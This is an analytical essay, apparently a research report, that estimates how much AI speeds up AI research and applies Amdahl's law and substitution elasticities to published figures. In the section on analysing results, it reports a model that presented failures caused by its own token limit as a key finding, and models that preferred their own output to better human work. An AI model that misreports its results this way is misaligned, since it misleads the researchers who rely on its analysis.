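Anthropic has also compared AI's choices with those of its own staff. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for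 Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The test covers only moments when the person's choice had room for improvement, so it doesn't show that AI has better judgement overall. If researchers go wrong in one decision out of ten, a model that wins 64% of those cases would improve about 6% of all decisions. But if it chose worse than the researcher in a tenth of the other cases, it would make 9% of all decisions worse. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, though a Claude judge could favour the way newer Claude models reason.

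### Choosing the problem

Strategic taste is harder to test because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good, and nobody finds out how the rejected directions would have gone. Anthropic therefore built a test called TASTE from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, who rated research proposals written by Claude. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

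On this evidence, AI is clearly worse than people at picking the proposals that people prefer. But the researchers' initial ratings matched each other only 53% of the time, and agreement improved after they discussed the proposals and Anthropic kept only the most confident ratings. With so little initial agreement, experts' preferences are an unreliable guide to which project would succeed.

In interviews for its November report, OpenAI asked where the ideas behind its models came from. According to The Rundown AI, the interviewees credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. They criticised the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

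"Helped generate" could mean, for example, that an agent proposed a new training method, or that it plotted some results in which a researcher noticed a pattern. Only the first would mean that AI had begun to replace people at having ideas. Researchers may also remember their own part better than the agent's. The interviews are good evidence that AI has started to contribute to the ideas in leading models, but we can't tell from them how large its share is.

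Academic scientists mostly bring their own ideas to AI. According to Liao and colleagues, 68% of the scientists they studied used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36% of the messages about ideas, brought a specific question for it to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose what to investigate in 23%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

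Scientists surveyed for a study estimated that developing ideas would take them about twice as long without AI (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

A researcher who has ideas twice as fast may not get much more done. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists for Google and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Owen's interviewees also said that planning takes little of their time, so speeding it up would free few hours. But choosing a better problem can be worth far more than the time it takes.

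### Analysing results

Analysis involves deciding whether a result is real, what caused it and whether it matters. AI can already save a lot of time when the answer is quick to check. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, roughly ten times as fast, though Anthropic presumably picked an impressive example.

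In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the work by the standards it applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

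In one example of bad analysis, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data were accurate, but the failures were caused by the token limit GPT-6 Astra had set.

Epoch AI published a second round in November with newer models, again graded by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by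 people, so having a model review its own analysis may not catch these faults.

The result makes AI look less capable than it is. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten criteria will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Epoch AI had also removed a chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the remaining tasks, no matter how many others it can already do.

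TasteVal and Epoch AI's test differ in several ways, which may explain why AI can beat experts in the first and fail every task in the second.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's November test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a score on a set problem | Produce work that an employee could hand in |
| Feedback | A score for each entry | No automatic score |
| What counts | The final entry, usually after many attempts | All the criteria for the task |
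| Standard | The best of at least two experts, working under the same limits | What Epoch AI expects of its staff |
| Best result | Opus 5.5, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 | Fable 5.2, with 82% of the criteria met |

The difference in feedback probably matters most. A model in TasteVal can benefit from a change that raises its score even if it is wrong about why the change helped. If GPT-6 Astra had made its token mistake there, it would probably have seen a poor score and tried something else. At Epoch AI, the explanation was part of the work, and the model had no score to show that it was wrong.

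Jaffe and Sherburn saw similar weaknesses in analysis, although these rarely lowered scores on their test. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result held.

Skipping this step can easily produce false findings. If a researcher tests ten equally good patterns of sparsity, and identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the ten will on average look almost half a point better than a typical one. This does no harm in a contest, since the winning pattern is as good as any other. But a team at an AI company might build the supposed improvement into a large training run and waste weeks on it.

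No one has published an activity speedup for this kind of interpretation. Hong and colleagues point out that people still have to evaluate the AI's output and fix each mistake. A researcher can quickly spot a cluttered chart, but may have to go through the whole experiment again to find out that a "key finding" came from a badly chosen setting. In that case AI would save little or no time.

### Reading

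AI researchers read to keep up with new papers, learn unfamiliar methods and check whether someone has already tried their idea. The best data on how AI affects reading come from academic scientists. Liao and colleagues studied scientists in seven fields, from biology to physics. Only one of these fields was computer science, so most participants were not AI researchers.

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, the largest share of any activity, and writing and communication made up 27%. Like OpenAI's token counts, these figures don't measure time spent.

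The 251 participants surveyed estimated that they work about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality, and that coding would take almost three times as long without it. If coding sped up that much and work on ideas sped up about twofold, some other activities, possibly including reading, must have sped up less than 1.9-fold for the answers to be consistent.

There are good reasons to think these estimates are too high. About 45% of respondents said that time spent checking or correcting AI's answers limits its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the figures because, he says, people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. The participants had all signed up for a programme that gave them free access to AI.

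Google's survey implies a much smaller speedup. Scientists in it said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, so someone who works 40 hours would get about 47 hours of work done, a speedup of about 1.18. The two surveys may be consistent, because scientists could be 1.9 times as fast at the tasks they use AI for and still spend most of the week on other things.

CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. Researchers who want to build on a paper can therefore have an agent check that its code works, which might have taken them days. They would still need to find out whether the method helps with their own model.

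These studies don't measure what researchers miss when AI reads for them, so they may overstate how much time it saves overall. A summary might leave out a failed experiment that the paper mentions only in an appendix, and the researcher might then spend a week repeating it. Some people also get ideas from details they weren't looking for, which a summary might omit.

### Coordination

Coordination includes meetings, progress reports, requests for help, dividing chips between teams and agreeing on which improvements go into the next model. There is very little direct evidence about how AI affects it. Microsoft's developers spend about 12% of their time on communication and meetings, but no AI company seems to have published a similar figure for its researchers or measured how that share changed as they began to use agents. TasteVal provides no evidence on coordination because its problems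 don't require any.

The closest thing to direct evidence is that OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help less often than they used to. An Anthropic employee described the same change. The employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script running, and each favour left the two people slightly more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration".

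Requests for help are probably the easiest part of coordination to automate, because the researcher only needs an answer. If two teams want the same thousand chips next week, an agent can suggest how to divide them, but someone with authority over both teams has to enforce the decision. Asking colleagues for help may also keep teams informed about each other's work. A person who helps a colleague with a script learns what the colleague is working on, and may know that another team tried it in the spring. Without such conversations, teams might repeat each other's experiments or need more meetings to avoid doing so.

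AI could reduce coordination indirectly if companies needed fewer people. OpenAI surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A cut of that size would shrink a team of ten to six, and the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other would fall from 45 to 15.

Whether coordination time shrinks depends on how the company uses the time AI saves. Suppose a team of 20 people each spend five hours a week on coordination, for a total of 100 hours. If AI lets ten people do the same work, and each person's coordination time is proportional to their number of colleagues, the total falls to about 24 hours. If the company keeps all 20 people and runs twice as many projects, each needing as much coordination as before, the total rises to 200 hours.

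The second case looks closer to what is happening so far. Anthropic says its staff are working faster and covering a broader range of work, and the scientists in Google's survey mostly put the time they saved into more research. Agents can take over some of the communication, as in Anthropic's safety project, where they shared findings with one another as they worked. But those agents were all working on one problem with an agreed score, so they had no competing goals to settle. Until a company measures the hours, it is most sensible to assume that coordination takes about as long per project as it did before AI, an activity speedup of 1.

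## Calculating the speedup with Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law combines the time shares and speedups of different activities into one labour speedup. For example, if a researcher's coding takes a fifth of the time it used to and meetings take as long as before, the researcher works between one and five times as fast, depending on how the working week was originally divided between the two.

### Amdahl's argument about computers

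Amdahl's law comes from a 1960s dispute about computer design. Some engineers believed that single processors were reaching their limits and that only many processors working together could bring large gains. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disagreed. About 40% of executed instructions were what he called data management housekeeping, a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to require doing one step after another, so adding processors wouldn't speed it up.

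Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work, so the computer would be five times as fast even if everything else took no time. Cutting it to a third would raise the limit to 7.5. Amdahl gave the range as five to seven and concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

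Amdahl's paper has no equations, so the formula named after him came later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI. The paper treats agents as the processors and work that needs new human thinking as the part that can't be divided among them, so adding agents speeds up only the routine part.

### From time shares to a speedup

Suppose a project used to take *T* hours, and activity *i* took a fraction *f*ᵢ of them. If that activity now goes *s*ᵢ times as fast, it takes *f*ᵢ*T*/*s*ᵢ hours. Adding up all the activities gives the new length of the project, and dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup. *T* cancels out, leaving:

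labour speedup = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ/*s*ₙ)

The time shares must add up to 1, and an activity that AI doesn't affect has a speedup of 1. The formula counts people's working hours, so it leaves out days spent waiting for a training run. It also assumes that the project's work stays the same. Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors often tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, and researchers with agents may do the same.

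If AI speeds up only one activity, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) illustrates this with chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs and AI makes that work 20 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.235 times as fast. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − *f*), which is 1.25 in this case. Making the design work instant instead of 20 times as fast would therefore speed up the project by only about another 1%.

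The maximum speedup is useful for checking claims because calculating it requires only the share of time an activity takes. Microsoft's developers spend about 20% of their time coding and debugging, so making both instant would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1.25. If coding takes 40% of an AI researcher's time and debugging is 70% of that, as one of Owen's interviewees guessed, instant debugging would give a speedup of at most 1.39.

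Amdahl's law also gives the minimum share of time an activity must have taken to produce a given labour speedup by itself. For a speedup of *S*, that share is 1 − 1/*S*. A reader of Redwood Research's blog would be surprised if engineers sped up less than fourfold when AI writes 90% of their committed code. For coding alone to produce a fourfold speedup, it must have taken at least 75% of their time.

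### A worked example

The time shares and speedups in this example are invented. A research team used to spend 100 hours on a project, and AI now speeds up every activity, though by very different amounts. The last column shows the labour speedup if one activity went twice as fast again and the others stayed the same.

| Activity | Hours before AI | Activity speedup | Hours with AI | Share of the new total | Labour speedup if this activity's speedup doubled |
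|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 5 | 8.0 | 19% | 2.57 |
| Running and monitoring | 15 | 4 | 3.8 | 9% | 2.44 |
| Analysis | 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 17% | 2.56 |
| Ideas | 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 19% | 2.58 |
| Reading | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Coordination | 15 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 32% | 2.77 |
| Total | 100 | | 42.9 | 100% | |

The project now takes 42.9 hours, so the labour speedup is 100/42.9, or about 2.33. If AI made coding instant but didn't help with anything else, the speedup would be only 1.67. The team's speedup is higher, even though its coding is only five times as fast, because AI also saves 25 hours on other activities.

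Coordination now takes more time than any other activity. Each project needs slightly less of it than before, but the team finishes projects more than twice as fast, so coordination takes up more of the week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would go from six hours of coordination to almost 13.

OpenAI expects this kind of shift, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the example, doubling the coding speedup would save only four more hours, while doubling the coordination speedup would save almost seven. Work on ideas took a quarter as long as coding before AI but now takes slightly longer than coding, so doubling its speedup would save slightly more time than doubling the coding speedup.

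Each further increase in coding speed also adds less. Going from 5 to 10 times as fast raises the labour speedup by 0.24, and going from 10 to 20 raises it by another 0.14. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, the labour speedup would be 2.87.

### Two kinds of average

The formula averages the fraction of time left in each activity, weighted by the old hours, so the overall speedup is a weighted harmonic mean of the activity speedups. Averaging the speedups directly with the same weights gives 3.3 in the example, which is too high because activities that are already fast count for too much.

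The same mistake can happen within a single activity. One of Owen's interviewees warned that the effect of automation could vary greatly between instances of the same task. Suppose 30 of the 40 coding hours go ten times as fast and the other ten go twice as fast. The average speedup, weighted by hours, is 8, but the coding now takes three hours plus five, or eight hours instead of 40, so it is five times as fast.

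The ordinary average is correct if it is weighted by the *new* hours. If *g*ᵢ is an activity's share of working time now that researchers use AI, the labour speedup is *g*₁*s*₁ + *g*₂*s*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*s*ₙ, which again gives 2.33 here. This version is useful because companies can measure how their researchers spend time today but can no longer observe how they spent it before AI. Putting today's shares into the original formula would wrongly give 1.64.

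Either version has to leave out time "saved" on things that researchers would never have built by hand.

### How errors in the inputs carry through

An activity's current time share also indicates how much its speedup matters. If we have underestimated the activity's speedup by 10%, the labour speedup rises by roughly 10% times that share. A 10% error therefore changes the result by about 3% for coordination and by less than 0.5% for reading.

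A large error in the coding speedup matters more if the estimate is too high than if it is too low. The success rates of OpenAI's agents supported a speedup of roughly 1.1 to 2.3 for delegated coding, well below the 5 in the example. Using 2.3 for all coding lowers the labour speedup from 2.33 to 1.91, and using 1.1 lowers it to 1.40. A coding speedup of 45, the factor by which Anthropic's code output per engineer has grown, would raise it from 2.33 to only 2.80. Whether coding is twice or five times as fast therefore matters much more than whether it is 20 or 45 times as fast.

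Errors in time shares matter when they confuse an activity that AI speeds up a lot with one that it speeds up little. If a survey wrongly counted ten hours of coordination as coding, the true labour speedup would be 2.00 instead of 2.33. If the ten hours were actually running and monitoring, it would be 2.30, because AI speeds up that work about as much as coding. A survey is therefore still quite useful if it can't separate coding from monitoring, but not if it can't separate coding from coordination.

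Errors in several estimates can add up. Suppose the plausible speedups are 2 to 10 for coding, 2 to 8 for running and monitoring, 1.2 to 3 for analysis, 1 to 2 for ideas, 1.2 to 5 for reading and 1 to 1.5 for coordination. Taking all the lowest values gives a labour speedup of 1.4, and taking all the highest gives 3.7. The true speedup would probably lie well inside that range unless the errors have a common cause, such as researchers overestimating everything AI does for them. Coding takes only 19% of the new working time, but it contributes most to the uncertainty because it would be slow again at the low end of its range.

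Once AI has greatly sped up some activities, the overall labour speedup depends almost entirely on how long the others take. If coding, running, analysis and reading all became instant, ideas and coordination would still take 22 hours, for a labour speedup of 4.6. Better measurements of coding would then not improve the estimate. If everything except choosing ideas became instant, and choosing ideas took as long as before, the labour speedup would be 50 for an original time share of 2% and 10 for a share of 10%. Both percentages are compatible with what Owen's interviewees said about planning. Chan and colleagues also note a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly these will constrain progress.

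However, a time share measures how long people spent on an activity, which may be longer than the work required. A company could halve its meetings without any help from AI, and it has more reason to do so when meetings are the bottleneck.

### What a tenfold speedup would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from the pace of Anthropic's progress that AI may be making the company's researchers about ten times as fast, but considers the figure very uncertain. The estimate doesn't come from time shares, but we can use Amdahl's law to work out what a tenfold speedup would require of each activity.

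For a tenfold speedup, the team in the example would have to finish its 100-hour project in 10 hours. Coordination originally took 15 hours and now takes 13.6, so even if everything else were instant, it would have to go at least 1.5 times as fast as it originally did. More realistically, if coding, running, analysis and reading each went 20 times as fast, they would take 3.75 hours. That would leave 6.25 hours for ideas and coordination, which originally took 25, so both would have to go four times as fast.

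There is little public evidence that AI speeds up choosing ideas or coordinating that much. If Anthropic's researchers are ten times as fast, AI must help with these activities far more than outsiders can see, or the activities always took less than a quarter of researchers' time, or researchers now do a different mix of work.

Forecasters had a similar argument about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over its own development. In the scenario, AI research speeds up fivefold at the "superhuman coder" milestone, when an AI can do any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Coding alone could produce that speedup only if it took at least 80% of researchers' time. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this objection to the scenario's speedups.

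The objection is weaker for the scenario's next milestone, an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster. By definition, such an AI has no slow activities left. The post's author later accepted that the law need not limit progress once AI reaches each milestone, but reaching one may still take a long time, since the last few skills could be the hardest to automate.

*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* suggests that human research might be slow because of something people are bad at, in which case an AI that was good at it could save far more time than we expect. The formula allows for this, because an activity that people are bad at will have a large time share. But being very fast at some activities can't make up for being slow at others. Suppose research consists of 200 activities that each take at least 0.1% of the time, and AI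 is vastly better than people at 150 of them. The other 50 take at least 5% of the time, so if AI doesn't help with those, the labour speedup can't exceed 20.

### Published estimates

Few published estimates apply Amdahl's law to time shares for AI research, and none of those discussed here uses measured shares and speedups for a full list of activities. The clearest example is METR's forecast *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses the law directly. Kwa (2026), who also wrote that forecast, later estimated the speedup at Anthropic from the company's code output. Redwood Research published one guess for research engineering alone and another for all of Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise output in academic research, including computer science. The table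 recomputes each result with Amdahl's law.

| Source | Inputs | Published speedup | Speedup by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, for January 2026 | AI automates 25–50% of the work, which then takes no human time | 1.33–2 | 1.33–2 |
| Kwa, for April–June 2026 | Coding took 50% of the time, code output rose eightfold, nothing else sped up | 2.83 | 1.78 if coding is eight times as fast, and never above 2 |
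| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Research engineering is 1.75 times as fast | 1.55 | 1.55 if engineering took half the time and other work is 1.39 times as fast |
| Anthropic, chemistry with current AI | 40% of the time is physical work, and the rest speeds up as much as computing research (1.96) | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| Anthropic, laboratory sciences with full automation of other work | 40% of the time is physical work, and the rest takes no time | 3–4 | 2.5 |

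METR's arithmetic is right, but its inputs are educated guesses. METR also assumes that automated work takes people no time. If researchers still spent a fifth of the hours that work used to take on instructing and checking the AI, the speedup range would be 1.25 to 1.67. The forecast's median date for 99% automation is late 2032. The formula would then give a labour speedup of 100, but only 50 if the true figure were 98%.

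METR suggests several ways to measure the automated fraction. One is to have AI judge the success and difficulty of tasks in the records of real coding agents, much as OpenAI has since done. Another is to ask employees how much faster they work and solve the formula for the fraction, so a reported speedup of 2 means that AI has automated 50%. This fraction can't be used to check the employees' answers, because it is calculated from them.

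Redwood Research estimates, with low confidence, that AI speeds up research engineering by a factor of 1.75 and AI research overall by a factor of 1.55. It didn't derive the overall guess from Amdahl's law, but we can use the law to check whether the two figures are consistent. If AI helped only with engineering, engineering would have to take 83% of the time to produce the overall speedup. The guess therefore makes sense only if nearly all the work is engineering or, more plausibly, AI also helps noticeably with the rest.

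Anthropic's model covers scientists in general, so its results don't transfer directly to AI companies. The figures in the table come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), which also gives a 15- to 16-fold increase in fields such as computing if AI does all the non-physical work. Under Amdahl's law, that would leave 6–7% of the original hours. The chemistry figure for current AI is almost exactly what the law predicts if 40% of the time is physical work. The figure for full automation is well above the law's maximum, so the model must include an effect that the law leaves out, presumably that scientists can use more of the automated work to get more out of each hour in the laboratory.

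The model's time shares are also estimates. According to Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, they come from SciNet, a catalogue of research tasks that its makers built with a language model. Data gathering takes 28.6% of research time, data analysis 27.6% and writing 16%. These figures exclude teaching, peer review and other duties, which take 63.4% of a scientist's working time. Making data analysis instant would speed up research by a factor of at most 1.38. Data analysis takes only about 10% of total working time, so the maximum speedup for the whole job is 1.11. Any comparison between academics and company researchers has to count the same kinds of working hours for both groups.

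Kwa's estimate is the most detailed for an AI company and the hardest to reconcile with Amdahl's law. He assumes that coding takes 50% of working time, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If coding became instant and the other work took as long as before, a team could finish at most twice as many projects and, with the same amount of code per project, produce at most twice as much code. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output. Kwa therefore uses a different rule, in which extra code can partly substitute for other work, and estimates a speedup of 2.83 times.

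Some of the increase may come from writing more code for the same task. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 2.57 still leaves more than a threefold increase, which is above the limit of 2. Researchers may also have written code they didn't really need, such as Kwa's example of a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa allows for these problems in his central estimate of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

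Faster work outside coding would raise the limit, but that work would have to be more than 1.5 times as fast to explain a threefold increase. If it is not, each of Anthropic's projects must now contain more code than before, and the mix of work is no longer fixed, as Amdahl's law assumes it is.

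## When the mix of research work changes

Researchers who write more code per project than before may gain more than Amdahl's law predicts, because they can reorganise their work around the tasks that now take less time. In the sparse attention project, a researcher who needs a day to code each sparsity pattern will think carefully about which one to test. If an agent can code a pattern in minutes, the researcher can skip some of that thinking and test ten patterns.

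How much this helps depends on how well extra code, experiments or checks make up for work that is still slow. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose a given amount of coding takes 1% less time relative to meetings. A team that uses its time as well as possible will then do about σ% more coding for each meeting it holds. At σ = 0 it won't change the mix, because extra code is useless without more meetings. At σ = 1 the extra coding uses up all the time saved, so coding takes the same share of the week as before. Above 1, the team spends a larger share of its time on coding than it did without AI.

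### A formula for a changing mix

The general formula uses the same inputs as Amdahl's law, the time shares before AI (*f*) and the activity speedups (*s*):

labour speedup = (*f*₁*s*₁^(σ−1) + *f*₂*s*₂^(σ−1) + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 every exponent is −1, so the formula becomes 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches *s*₁^*f*₁ × *s*₂^*f*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*f*ₙ, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. At σ = 2 the formula gives the ordinary average of the speedups, weighted by the old hours. That average was too high for a team with a fixed mix, but it would be right for one that could easily replace slow work with fast work.

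The formula assumes that the team divides its hours to get the most research done. Each activity's new share of the time is then proportional to *f* × *s*^(σ−1). The table gives results for the hypothetical team that used to spend 40% of its time on coding and now codes five times as fast. The last column covers the case where coding becomes instant and nothing else speeds up.

| σ | Labour speedup | Coding's share of time with AI | Code written, compared with before AI | Labour speedup with instant coding only |
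|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 19% | 2.3 times | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.47 | 24% | 3.1 times | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 29% | 3.6 times | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 40% | 5 times | No limit |

For this team, going from σ = 0 to σ = 1 raises the overall speedup by only 22%, which is less than a plausible error in the coding speedup would change it. The value of σ matters much more when one activity becomes extremely fast and the others don't. At σ = 1, unlimited code could make up for any shortage of ideas or meetings, which can't be true. So even if σ = 1 describes a team well when coding is five times as fast, it probably won't when coding is 500 times as fast.

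### The case for weak links

Many economists expect σ to be well below 1. The economist Charles Jones points out that a computer on a desk today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). He compares this to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, and better engines could not have made up for the seal. In research, the weak link may be deciding what to do. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

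*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) works out what this implies for research as a whole. Suppose AI takes over a fixed set of research tasks, and the machines doing them become ever more plentiful. If σ is below 1, the people doing the remaining tasks eventually limit output. In the usual version of the model, research then gets a one-time boost, but the economy's long-run growth rate stays the same. If σ is exactly 1, the growth rate rises permanently. If σ is above 1, growth explodes even without further automation, because enough machines can stand in for the researchers. The paper gives this last result as a reason to treat values below 1 as the natural case.

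That is an argument from an implausible consequence, and it concerns machines and people across a whole economy over decades. We can't infer from it whether σ is 0.1 or 0.9 for a team at an AI company. Even with weak links, research keeps speeding up if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, because researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ at 0.3 and offer two kinds of evidence. First, studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ, the elasticity between tasks, must be lower still. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. They would expect this if σ is below 1, because something's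 share of spending then falls as it gets cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. The formula above would give about 4%, because it assumes that the people who used to do the automated work move to other work, while Jones and Tonetti leave all other inputs unchanged. For a research team that spends 40% of its time coding, again with σ = 0.5, instant coding makes the team 2.78 times as productive if the coders take up other work, but only 1.67 times if they sit idle. A company whose engineers can't do its scientists' work will therefore get a smaller gain than the formula gives.

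Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link model to research budgets. In one example, he uses an illustrative σ of 0.5 and assumes that a third of the budget pays for machines and materials. Making all of these infinitely productive speeds up progress 2.25 times, or 1.44 times if AI can do only half of the non-human tasks. If AI does all of the non-human tasks and 90% of the human tasks, the limit rises to 225 times. Jones expects much larger gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in fields that depend on physical experiments.

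### The case for reorganising

A company can also change how it does research. Coey (2025) objects that production functions aren't fixed, and that when one kind of work becomes much more productive, companies have a strong incentive to find ways of using it in place of another. An AI research team that used to spend an afternoon debating two designs can now build both. It can have an agent try a published method instead of studying the paper for two days. The agents in Anthropic's safety project may have beaten the human researchers by trying more things.

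That project had an agreed score. Without one, ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results that a person may have to interpret. I therefore expect σ to be higher for work like tuning a model's settings than for work like explaining why a model misbehaves.

The time a team has to adjust to a new model probably matters too, since redesigning a research process takes more than a week.

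*Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports this kind of adjustment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that teams had "rebalanced" around AI coding and that engineers now focus on review, complex problems and supervision. This shows that the mix of work has changed, but not that σ is high. If σ were below 1, engineers would spend a smaller share of their time writing code as AI made it faster. If reviewing code counts as part of coding, though, coding's share of their time may not have fallen.

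Optimists can also accept a low σ but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Charles Jones does, and therefore economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

### An estimate of σ for AI research

Kwa's estimate seems to be the only direct one for AI research. It starts from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output per person. That rise equals the coding speedup multiplied by the factor by which coding's share of working time changed. If coding used to take half the time and nothing else sped up, each value of σ therefore implies a particular coding speedup.

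| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Coding's share of time with AI | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's staff spend only 3.5% of their time coding. He thinks the true share is above 17% and the coding speedup below 23, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. The labour speedup barely changes from row to row, partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when output has risen about 7.4-fold.

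The lower limit on σ depends heavily on the eightfold figure. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, useful output rose only 4.4-fold. With coding kept at 17% of the time or more, σ could then be as low as 0.38. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that the true increase could be closer to 2.5-fold once low-value code is also removed, which would allow a σ of about 0.2. Kwa's evidence therefore counts against σ = 0, but it doesn't rule out Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

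Time records could be better evidence on this than line counts. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and has become ten times as fast relative to everything else. If it still takes half the time, σ is about 1. If its share has fallen to 24%, σ is about 0.5, and if it has fallen to 9%, σ is about 0. Anthropic should have the current shares from its automation index, though it would have to reconstruct the earlier ones. The resulting σ would still be an average across activities, and code may replace reading much more easily than it replaces meetings.

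### Extra work that is worth little

Some of the work that agents add is not much needed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) calls such work "Cadillac tasks". It covers 5,305 records of seven METR staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated that their tasks would have taken roughly 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. But when one staff member reviewed eight finished pieces of code, they said they would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those made up around 47% of the time the judge estimated AI had replaced. Anthropic's survey of its own staff found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

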